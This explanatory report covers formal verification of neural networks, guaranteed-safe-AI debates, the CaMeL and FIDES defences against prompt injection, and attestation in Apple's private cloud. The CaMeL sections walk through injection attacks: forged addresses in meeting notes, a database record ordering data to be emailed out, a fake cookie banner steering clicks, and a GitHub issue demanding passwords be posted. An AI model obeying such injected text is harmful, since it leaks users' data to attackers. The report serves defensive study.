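Two other tools solved every ACAS Xu problem within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. A network's size does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. The winner solved every problem for a network with 138 million parameters, but only three-fifths of the problems for networks with fewer than 80,000. The smaller networks were transformers, the type of network behind language models, and their operations are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU is.

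The shares of problems solved also depend on which problems people submit. One set, drawn from networks trained to be easy to certify, deliberately included problems that α,β-CROWN had earlier failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. It solved 63% of that set in the competition. The overall figure of 94% is therefore not an estimate of how often a verifier would succeed on a network from outside the competition.

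Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, on a set of problems that its own team had built with hidden counterexamples to catch such errors. Some errors may have gone unnoticed, because the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. ACT, the tool that came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the winner reported 123. ACT's proofs may be correct, but they can't be confirmed under this scoring method. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

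Vibecheck came second. Two researchers built it in two months by having Claude write the code. It solved 3,108 problems, and the organisers found no errors in its answers.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives guarantees for larger image classifiers without analyzing their units. It turns the original classifier into a new, "smoothed" one, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If one label clearly dominates, altering the original image slightly cannot change the result. Earlier work had introduced the method with weaker guarantees, but *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the strongest guarantee that a classifier's answers to noisy images can support.

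Let σ be the strength of the noise, p_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No change to the image smaller than

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. With only two labels, the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, it gives

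R = 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16.

A change of size 1 could turn one pixel value from black to white, or shift a thousand of them by about 3% of the full range each.

The formula is a theorem, but nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples, so the guarantee is statistical. For example, if 688 noisy copies all got the same label, one could be 99.9% confident that p_A was at least 0.99.

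On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories, the smoothed classifier was correct, with a guarantee against any change of size up to 0.5, on 49% of the images. For changes of size up to 2, the share fell to 19%. Stronger noise extends the guarantee but makes the classifier less accurate even when nobody is attacking it. The guarantee covers only small changes, so it would not apply to a large sticker on a stop sign. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so an operator who ran the original network once per image to save computing would lose it.

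### Why there is no such proof for a language model

Scale is one obstacle. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. He added that proofs which treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact are irrelevant to the real model. That goes too far, since at least one tool in the competition, PyRAT, can account for rounding. But his point about size still holds, as the largest network in the table has only 138 million parameters.

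*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certified which earlier words certain parts of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, attend to most when the numbers representing the input change slightly. The results through several layers relied partly on sampled estimates, with a safety margin added. The changes allowed were only 3 to 7% as large as the smallest change caused by replacing one token with another. An attacker who writes text has to change whole tokens, so the guarantee does not cover any other message.

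The second obstacle is that nobody can write the specification, and unlimited computing power would not change that. For images, a reasonable specification is that a slightly altered picture of a stop sign should still be classified as a stop sign. Text has no equivalent, because a change as small as adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Security is even harder to specify, because a request to forward a file may be legitimate in one email and an attack in another with the same wording, depending on who sent it and what the user wants.

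*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses a similar case, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on a great many facts about the world, so a specification would have to describe those facts too. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

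The safeNLP problems in the competition are a good example of what can be specified about language today. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. A network with 4,000 parameters then classifies the list, for instance as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. The specification defines a box containing the lists for a sentence and a set of automatically generated paraphrases, and requires the network to classify every point in the box correctly. The proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers, or paraphrases outside the box. A counterexample can also be a point that corresponds to no sentence.

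Software around the model can still enforce narrow restrictions, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, whatever the model does. CaMeL, a design that restricts what an agent may do with outside data, takes this approach, as do proofs about ordinary software.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI, and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want developers of the most dangerous systems to provide guarantees instead of test results. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of an absolute promise.

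One argument for formal proof is that tests cannot rule out failures that testers missed, particularly when other people are trying to find them. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A second argument comes from the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theoretical understanding later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

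Hatfield-Dodds replied that even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. His example was a proposal to make DNA-synthesis machines prove that each product is safe for humans, which he thought would require centuries of progress in biology. He would rather people spent their time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, also doubted that strong guarantees against major AI threats would arrive soon. One of his examples was the guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander, which covered the logic of its software but not the landing.

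*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, argues that a world model can be useful without being exact. The model may specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a proof that relies only on that bound will be sound if the bound holds. The same reasoning lets a verifier replace a ReLU unit with a straight line. The reply also recommends monitoring the system in use and switching to a simpler, safer system if events depart from the model. Every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, so it is better to state them where others can check them.

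The proposal also has an answer to the objection about size. The verifier can check each output before it takes effect, so nobody has to analyse billions of parameters. But that makes the world model and the specification even more important. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps will hold in reality with probability at least

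(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The reply therefore suggests giving guarantees for short periods and verifying the system again before it may continue.

These errors are more serious when there is an attacker, because they no longer occur at random. EchoLeak, for example, used an approved Microsoft service that would pass data on, a fact that a world model could easily omit. The critics are right that a proof would not have revealed the omission. An explicit list of assumptions would at least have given reviewers something to examine, but they would still have needed to do the threat analysis Hatfield-Dodds recommends.

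How much to expect from guarantees therefore depends on the system. Engineers can describe two aircraft with a few measurable quantities and well-understood physics. For an office assistant, which deals with people, documents and other companies' software, the critics' doubts are justified for now. Hatfield-Dodds and the reply's author both favour a mix of methods, though the reply's author expects that AI will make world models and proofs much less work to produce. Vibecheck is some evidence that AI can build verification tools, but it had a ready-made specification for every problem.

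### Proving it again after retraining

A proof about a network applies to one exact set of weights. Retraining changes the weights, so the verifier must check every property again, including those unrelated to the fault that prompted the retraining, though the specification can stay the same. ACAS Xu uses 45 separate networks, so retraining the one that did not match the lookup table would leave the proofs about the other 44 valid.

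Repeating the proofs also takes much less time now for networks of this size. The searches that Reluplex completed in 2017 took about ten days of computing in total. At 116 seconds each, the competition's 186 ACAS Xu problems take at most six hours, although on different hardware. A developer could run them again after every retraining. With randomized smoothing, the developer has to draw new noisy samples after retraining, because the retrained classifier may have a different p_A for each image.

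Compressing a network also changes what it computes, but the compressed network may still meet the specification if the original met it with some margin. In the two-unit example, the output never exceeds 2 and the limit is 2.5. A proof that compression changes the output by less than 0.5 for every permitted input would therefore show that the compressed network meets the specification too. The same argument works for light retraining if we can bound the difference between the old and new networks. Such a comparison requires properties that involve two networks at once, which the competition's new specification language can express.

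A proof stays valid when attackers improve, unlike the earlier test results for Claude, which the stronger version of Shade made out of date. However, attackers can still exploit what the proof does not cover. If someone feeds an aircraft a false position for the intruder, a verified network will give correct advice for the wrong situation. Engineers who replace a sensor, or the software that prepares its readings, therefore need to check that the network's inputs still mean what the specification assumes, even if the weights have not changed.

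## CaMeL: restricting an agent so that injected text cannot redirect it

Nobody can yet prove that a language model will ignore an attacker's instructions, but engineers can restrict what happens when it obeys them. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, proposes a way to do this called CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"). CaMeL puts the model inside ordinary software that fixes the agent's steps before the agent reads any outside text and checks each step before carrying it out.

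### A planner, a reader and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on a proposal by Willison (2023), *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, which divides the agent's work between two models. A planning model receives the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never sees the emails, web pages and files that the tools return. A quarantined model reads that material and answers questions about it, but cannot call tools. The planning model can refer to an answer by name, for example to have it shown to the user, without seeing its contents.

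In CaMeL, the planning model writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program, calls the tools, passes outside text to the quarantined model and stores the results where the planning model cannot read them. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection in a similar way, by fixing the command before the outside text arrives.

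The interpreter also attaches labels, or capabilities, to every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that these record where the value came from and who may read it. Tracking data like this is called information-flow control, and computer scientists have studied it since the 1970s. A value computed from several others inherits restrictions from all of them. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then a summary of both may go only to

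{Ann, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}.

A summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is labelled untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, its inputs and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

### One request, with and without an attack

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, reproduces an example from the CaMeL paper. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the name of the document. A simplified plan might be:

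```
notes    = find_latest_meeting_notes()
title    = ask_quarantined_model("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Without an attack, the quarantined model finds the document's title and Bob's address, and the interpreter labels both as coming from the notes. The interpreter then fetches the document, whose label lists the people who may read it. Bob is on the list, so the policy allows the email.

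Suppose an attacker has added a line to the notes saying that Bob's address has changed, and the quarantined model returns the forged address as Bob's. With the Dual LLM pattern alone, the attack would work. The attacker's text would never reach the planning model and every step would run as planned, but the document would go to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues added labels and policies to CaMeL to close this gap. The forged address does not belong to a permitted reader, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user whether to send it.

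To catch the forged address, the policy must check who may read the document or which addresses the user trusts. A label recording the address's source is not enough alone, because Bob's real address came from the same notes. If Bob did not yet have access to the document, the interpreter would also stop the genuine email until the user approved it.

The attacker could instead forge the document's title. The agent would then fetch a different file, and if Bob was allowed to read that file, the policy would let it through.

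### What the design guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) defines CaMeL's main guarantee, control-flow integrity, to mean that the agent can only follow a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information. Outside text may affect which of the plan's branches the agent takes, but it cannot add a step. CaMeL also guarantees that every tool call has passed the policies. The interpreter enforces both guarantees, so they don't depend on how persuasive the attacker's text is, and they still hold if either model is upgraded.

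The guarantees assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists poisoned tool descriptions, like those Invariant Labs demonstrated, as outside the scope of such defences. The planning model would also read any stranger's text that a user pasted into the request. A planning model with a backdoor could write a harmful plan without any injected text.

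Even when those assumptions hold, the agent can pass on false information. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant emailing today's schedule to the user's boss. An attacker's calendar entry can change anything in the body of the email, though not the recipient. The boss might then miss a meeting even though the agent kept to its plan and policies.

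Information can also leak through the agent's behaviour. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) analysed this for FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft, in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. They proved that secret data cannot flow directly to a place an outsider can observe, but an outsider may still learn something from which tools the agent calls. For example, if a plan opens one website after a positive medical test and another after a negative one, the visit alone reveals the result. The timing and size of network messages can leak information too. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive because, once an agent had read anything secret, it would essentially be unable to take any action an outsider could see.

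Someone also has to write and update the policies, a limitation that Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge. A sensible policy can easily miss an attack like EchoLeak, which sent Copilot's data out through an image address. A rule that company data may go only to permitted readers would address this attack if it counted displaying an image as sending data. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels, but EchoLeak's image address belonged to an approved site, so this rule would have missed it.

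CaMeL's policies examine one tool call at a time, so they cannot easily express a requirement about the whole task, such as that the agent must resolve or escalate a security incident before it finishes. CaMeLoT adds a check of the entire plan. It converts the program into a map of all the states the agent could pass through, then uses a model checker, a tool that searches every path, to test rules such as

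always (computer isolated from the network ⇒ approval given).

If a plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT rejects it before any tool runs and reports to the planning model which path failed, so that the model can repair the plan. CaMeLoT may also reject some safe plans, because it doesn't calculate how many times a loop will run. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objected that features of Python make this kind of analysis difficult. This is less of a problem for CaMeLoT because CaMeL's version of Python already leaves out some of the most troublesome features.

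When a policy blocks an action, the system can ask the user to approve it, though Debenedetti and colleagues warn that users tire of these requests. If the user approves the forged address in the example, the attacker gets the document.

### When one agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that several agents can each have CaMeL's protection and still be insecure as a group. They built a system in which a coordinating agent gave work to a database agent and a messaging agent, then asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A record in the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

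The database agent and the coordinator handled the record correctly, without showing it to their planning models. But the coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treats whatever the coordinator writes as its user's request. The messaging agent's planning model treated the attacker's instruction as trusted and added a step that emailed the data out. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, for any such group of agents with a tool that returns untrusted data, there is a request that causes this problem.

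The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent one channel for instructions and another for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains something derived from a tool's output. In tests on five models with 949 attacks each, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% may understate the risk, because the attacks were not designed to exploit the gap between agents. A company that connects a protected agent to another one therefore needs to check the combination, even if it has already checked both agents.

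### The cost in completed tasks

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks that the US AI Safety Institute also used. Later tests by others confirm the security but show that the agent completes far fewer tasks than it does under less restrictive defences. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL's published code, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. Two less restrictive defences each completed 59 and let through 4 and 24 attacks respectively. CaMeL also needs more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task.

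The score of zero is less impressive than CaMeL's design, since GPT-5.5 without CaMeL also resisted all 949 attacks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests. Benchmarks like these are more useful for measuring the drawbacks of CaMeL's guarantee.

CaMeL lowers agents' success rates, and the size of the drop depends heavily on the planning model, because it is difficult for the model to write a correct program for data it cannot see. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that require several agents, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average drop for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, was 13.4 points. Developers also had to describe the exact format of every tool's output, since the planning model could not see a result and adapt.

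### FIDES and the comparison with human approval

FIDES gives the planning model more freedom than CaMeL. The model chooses one step at a time, and the software shows it trusted results and hides untrusted ones. The model may read hidden text if necessary, but the software then treats everything it decides as untrusted and blocks consequential actions. The planning model can also send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email proposes a meeting. An attacker can still make the answer wrong but cannot put an instruction in it.

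The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that Costa and colleagues' agents completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack. The last column gives the percentage of tasks in which the right steps depend on data the agent has to read first.

| Environment | Undefended agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks | Steps depend on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
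| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

The researchers themselves counted 152 successful attacks against the undefended agent and none against the two agents with policy checks, after excluding cases that AgentDojo had misjudged. FIDES reduced average task completion across the four environments from 84% to 50%. A better model helped here too, as FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1 instead of 41%.

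Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that this comparison is unfair. Many real agents ask for approval before every consequential action, so the undefended agent's score assumes that a person is available to answer. They therefore counted the tasks that agents running on o3-mini finished without asking anyone. An ordinary agent that had to ask before each consequential action finished 24.3%, and FIDES finished 50.1%. Prudentia, their improved version of FIDES, finished 59.1% because it knows the policies and can take them into account when planning. Their argument is strong when applied to products that ask every time, but it doesn't apply to agents that people already allow to act without asking.

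Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each action. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user answers one question instead of ten. But vouching for the email makes all of it trusted, including any hidden text. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would approve and refuse correctly, so their results don't show whether fewer questions lead to better decisions.

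### Agents that operate a whole computer

An agent that operates a desktop normally looks at the screen before every click, but CaMeL's planning model cannot. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program in advance, with branches for events that might occur, such as a cookie banner covering the page. A quarantined vision model then reports which event has occurred. The average plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo.

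They tested this version on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without the restriction. The restricted agent completed 28% of them on a single attempt, and 57% when a task counted as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. Reaching 57% in practice would require a way to pick out the successful attempt, and the failed attempts would have to do no damage. The restricted agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unrestricted one. A similar adaptation of FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the full history to the planning model at every step.

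The vision model also exposes the agent to an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie banner. The plan included a step for closing such banners, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site while still following its plan. Policies offer little protection here because a click, unlike a "send email" command, can do different things depending on what is under the pointer, such as closing a window or deleting a file. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and using a second model as a check. These defenses stopped some versions of the attack but not others.

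### Information-flow control in products

In May 2026 Microsoft added an experimental version of FIDES to Agent Framework, its software for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts GitHub issues, one of which tells it to read a file of passwords and post them in a public comment. Guan's attacks had made real coding agents do much the same. The model may obey and read the file, but FIDES labels the file's contents as private, and the comment tool accepts only public data, so the post would need a person's approval.

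This protection depends on developers labelling everything correctly. In this version, a tool that a developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public, the least safe assumption. Microsoft has asked for feedback on a stricter default. It also worked with GitHub on experimental support in Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, but that support doesn't yet cover every tool. GitHub's labels treat everything in a private repository as trusted, which will be wrong whenever an employee copies in a bug report from a customer.

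Google has borrowed part of the idea for Chrome's agent. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, vetoes actions that don't fit the user's goal. Google Cloud says the critic receives only a description of the proposed action, so text on a malicious page cannot reach it directly. But the main planning model still reads web pages, which is why Google calls it "inherently vulnerable" to indirect prompt injection. Because the veto depends on a model's judgement, Chrome doesn't have CaMeL's guarantee that outside text cannot add a step.

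### Tasks that cannot be planned in advance

The main objection to CaMeL is that many useful tasks can't be planned before the agent reads the data. A user who asks an agent to complete today's to-do list expects it to read the list and then work out what to do. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed no tasks for three agents that handled GitHub projects, shopping and everyday errands, because the planning model could not write a complete plan. Other systems that plan first have related problems. ACE, for example, describes the tools it will need and then looks for matching real ones, and *SPA* (2026) notes that ACE has to stop if there is no match.

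Foerster and colleagues reply that tasks often depend on the data less than they seem to, since a good planner can foresee most of what might happen. AgentDojo gives this some support, since by Costa and colleagues' classification the right steps depend on the data in only about 20 of its 97 tasks. FIDES can handle some of those 20 by asking questions with a fixed set of answers. But AgentDojo's tasks are short and tidy, and the failures in *Agent-Sentry* suggest that the proportion of such data-dependent tasks may be much higher in ordinary work.

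Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include some of CaMeL's designers, largely accept the objection. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to provide reliable guarantees, and recommend building agents for particular jobs instead. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action that could do harm. They describe six designs that follow this principle, including the Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL's method of writing a program. In the strictest design, an agent, such as one for customer service, chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. In another, which could search a company's files for invoices, a separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no. A malicious file could be wrongly counted as an invoice, but could not affect how the agent treats the other files.

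Some requests are difficult because of what the user wants. Several of the banking tasks that FIDES refused required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. A user who asks for this gives control to whoever wrote the file, and even a very capable planner cannot tell from the request alone whether that person should have it. The software can limit the payment to known recipients or a maximum amount, or it can show the user the payment and ask for approval. For requests that only require planning ahead, such as sending Bob his document, better planning models should continue to reduce the loss of usefulness from the security restrictions.

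## Apple's private cloud and proved software: verifying what surrounds the model

CaMeL's guarantees come from its interpreter, which is ordinary software. A customer who sends a request to a remote server has to trust that the server is running that interpreter and that the interpreter has no flaw an attacker could use. Attestation can show which software a server is running, and formal proof can show what the software does. Apple has used attestation since 2024 to protect requests that iPhones send to its AI servers. In October 2026, Anthropic published proofs, written by Claude, about 123 open-source code libraries.

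### How a phone checks a server

An iPhone runs small AI models itself but sends harder requests to larger models in a data centre. End-to-end encryption, which keeps iMessages private from Apple, can't protect these requests, because the model has to read a request to answer it. Most companies therefore just promise not to keep or look at what users send. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* points out that outsiders can't check such a promise. The company may also break it by accident, for instance if a new version of its software logs more than the old one. *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Mortensen, 2025) contrasts such promises with technical limits on what a service can do.

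Private Cloud Compute is Apple's attempt at such limits. The original servers use Apple's own chips and a reduced operating system that has no remote login and no general-purpose logging. A server deletes each request after answering it. It also changes the encryption keys for its storage at every restart, which makes anything left there unreadable. Before sending anything, the phone has to establish that it is dealing with one of these servers:

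1. Apple certifies each server before it enters service. The certificate covers cryptographic keys held in the server's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that is designed never to release them.
2. For every version of the server software, Apple adds a measurement to a public log. A measurement is a hash of the code, and nobody can remove one from the log without others being able to detect it.
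3. The phone contacts the service through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address. It presents a single-use credential that shows it may use the service but not whose phone it is. Apple's software replies with a small set of available servers.
4. The phone checks each server's certificate and its attestation, which contains the measurement of the software it is running. It then looks for that measurement in the log.
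5. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed these checks can read it.

Without the log, phones would accept software that Apple had signed, so Apple, or someone who stole its signing keys, could prepare a version that copied certain people's requests. Phones instead refuse any version whose measurement isn't in the public log. Apple could still list harmful software, but it couldn't easily hide having done so.

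Researchers can download the software and compare it with the log. Apple provides tools for this, including a simulated server that runs on a Mac, and pays for reports of important flaws. It publishes source code only for some security-critical parts, so researchers have to examine the rest as compiled programs. Apple promises to publish each version within 90 days of listing it in the log, or once the relevant updates are available if that is sooner. A phone could therefore send requests to servers running a version for weeks before any outsider had examined it, and exposing a harmful version afterwards would not protect the requests it had already handled.

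### What users still have to trust

The phone relies on Apple's certificate to establish that a server is genuine, so it would accept a fake server if Apple certified one. To prevent this, Apple images the components in high resolution before sealing each server, fits a switch that detects tampering, and checks the hardware again at the data centre, where an outside observer monitors the process. Apple (2025) also published a SOC 3 report, a standard public audit report, on how it prepared servers in the year to 31 July 2025. This is evidence about Apple's procedures, but a phone cannot check them. Apple also writes the phone software that performs the checks, so users must trust that too.

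Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access might still break into a server, so it tries to stop the attacker from choosing whose requests that server receives. The software that assigns servers receives nothing that identifies the user, and the phone encrypts each request so that only a few servers can read it. If there were 10,000 servers and five could read each request, one compromised server could read about one request in 2,000.

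### TEE.fail

Other companies' attestation hardware has proved easier to break than its customers might have expected. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP create a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, and Nvidia offers something similar for graphics processors. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, these products aim to protect a customer's data even from an attacker who controls the rest of the machine.

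In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that they could extract the secret keys this protection depends on. They placed a small device between a memory module and its slot and recorded the encrypted traffic. The processors always encrypted the same value at the same address identically, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover keys. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000 and the attack worked on fully updated machines. The researchers noted that earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

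Some of the stolen keys were attestation keys, which an attacker can use to sign a false statement about what a machine is running. SecurityWeek reports that these keys also undermine Nvidia's protection. In one demonstration, the researchers ran work on a graphics processor outside the protected environment and still passed Nvidia's attestation.

A remote hacker can't do this to a server in a guarded building. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that the attacker must fit the device and compromise the core of the operating system, although the attack then takes only three minutes. But the cloud company's staff may be able to do both, and many customers buy this hardware so that they don't have to trust those staff. If the customer's software accepts any genuine chip, someone could also buy a server of the same type, extract its key at home and impersonate a trusted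 machine.

In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no fix because SEV-SNP was never meant to resist physical attacks. This matches AMD's published specification, but a customer who took a valid attestation to mean that the cloud company could not read their data was relying on a guarantee AMD had not given.

### Google's version, and Apple's move to Google's servers

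Two weeks after AMD's notice, Google announced Private AI Compute, its equivalent of Apple's service. According to The Hacker News (2025), it runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips, and its trusted machines use protected environments based on AMD hardware. Google states in its technical description that only attested software can run on these machines, that administrators cannot access them, and that the machines check one another before exchanging data.

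Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the design. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days examining the overall architecture, the encrypted channels and the hardened AI chips (NCC Group, 2025). The review excluded the platform based on AMD SEV-SNP, one of the technologies that TEE.fail had just broken. An attacker would still have to reach Google's servers, so the exclusion doesn't mean that Private AI Compute is insecure. However, users depend on Google's physical security for part of what attestation was supposed to guarantee.

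In June 2026 Apple also began using hardware of the kind that TEE.fail had broken. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new Siri runs a 1.2-trillion-parameter model, based on Gemini, on Nvidia processors in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists Intel TDX, Nvidia's protection and Google's Titan security chip among the components.

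Apple writes that it doesn't rely on these technologies alone. For components that could leak user data, attestation must depend on hardware from at least two independent makers, so a stolen Intel key should not be enough. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service. This should defeat an attacker who extracts a key from a server bought elsewhere, because that server would not be listed. Both measures make a TEE.fail attack harder, but someone inside the data centre with access to a listed machine remains a danger. Apple said it would phase in all the protections over a summer preview, so the first users did not have all of them.

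Outsiders will be able to inspect more of this system than they can of most cloud services. Apple promises to publish all the compiled software, and Google Cloud says the two companies developed the underlying host software together as open source.

### Proofs about 123 libraries

Every phone will accept a version in Apple's public log even if it has a flaw. Formal proof can sometimes rule out such flaws. In May, Apple (2026) published a blueprint for formally verifying its own cryptography library, and five months later Anthropic reported a much broader project.

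The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any crash it. Many crashes come from memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory meant for its data. Attackers can use these errors to steal data or run their own code. For each library, volunteers or Google's staff write small test programs that pass inputs to some of its functions.

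Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its staff and Theorem, a company that specialises in formal proof, had Claude prove properties of these test programs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the number of programs as 239. The property was the same for each:

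for every input x smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally when run on x.

A normal exit means no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their code). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. In some cases it had to repair the code before it could complete a proof, and the guarantee does not cover the unrepaired version.

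The proofs assume that a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system is accurate, and that the program does one thing at a time. They cover only the functions that the test programs call. Each library has about two test programs on average, so an application may well use functions that no proof covers, or use covered functions in a different way.

Because the proofs concern compiled code, nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. However, most servers use x86 processors, and the proofs don't carry over to the same library compiled for x86, because its instructions are different. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering a complete x86 program running on Linux, which the two companies believe is the first published proof of its kind. Leip notes that x86 is harder to model than RISC-V but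 much more widely used.

### The comparison with seL4

seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system), is the usual example of how much work such proofs used to take. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) states that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about 435 lines of code per person-year. In *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, Smith (2026) gives a total for Claude's project that is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof.

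The seL4 researchers proved that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires, whereas Claude proved only that programs don't fail in certain ways. A library that turned every photograph into a grey square could still satisfy Claude's specification. Anthropic's project therefore did not produce 123 equivalents of seL4, but the comparison does show that proofs no longer need years of expert work for each piece of software.

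### Why nobody has to trust the author

A formal proof can be reliable even if it runs to 180 million lines, too many for anyone to read, or was written by a language model, which can argue convincingly for false conclusions. A separate program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by one of a small set of rules, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. This checker is short enough for experts to examine closely. Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works, whoever suggested it. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that nonsense invented by an AI does no harm, since the checker will reject it and the AI will have to try again.

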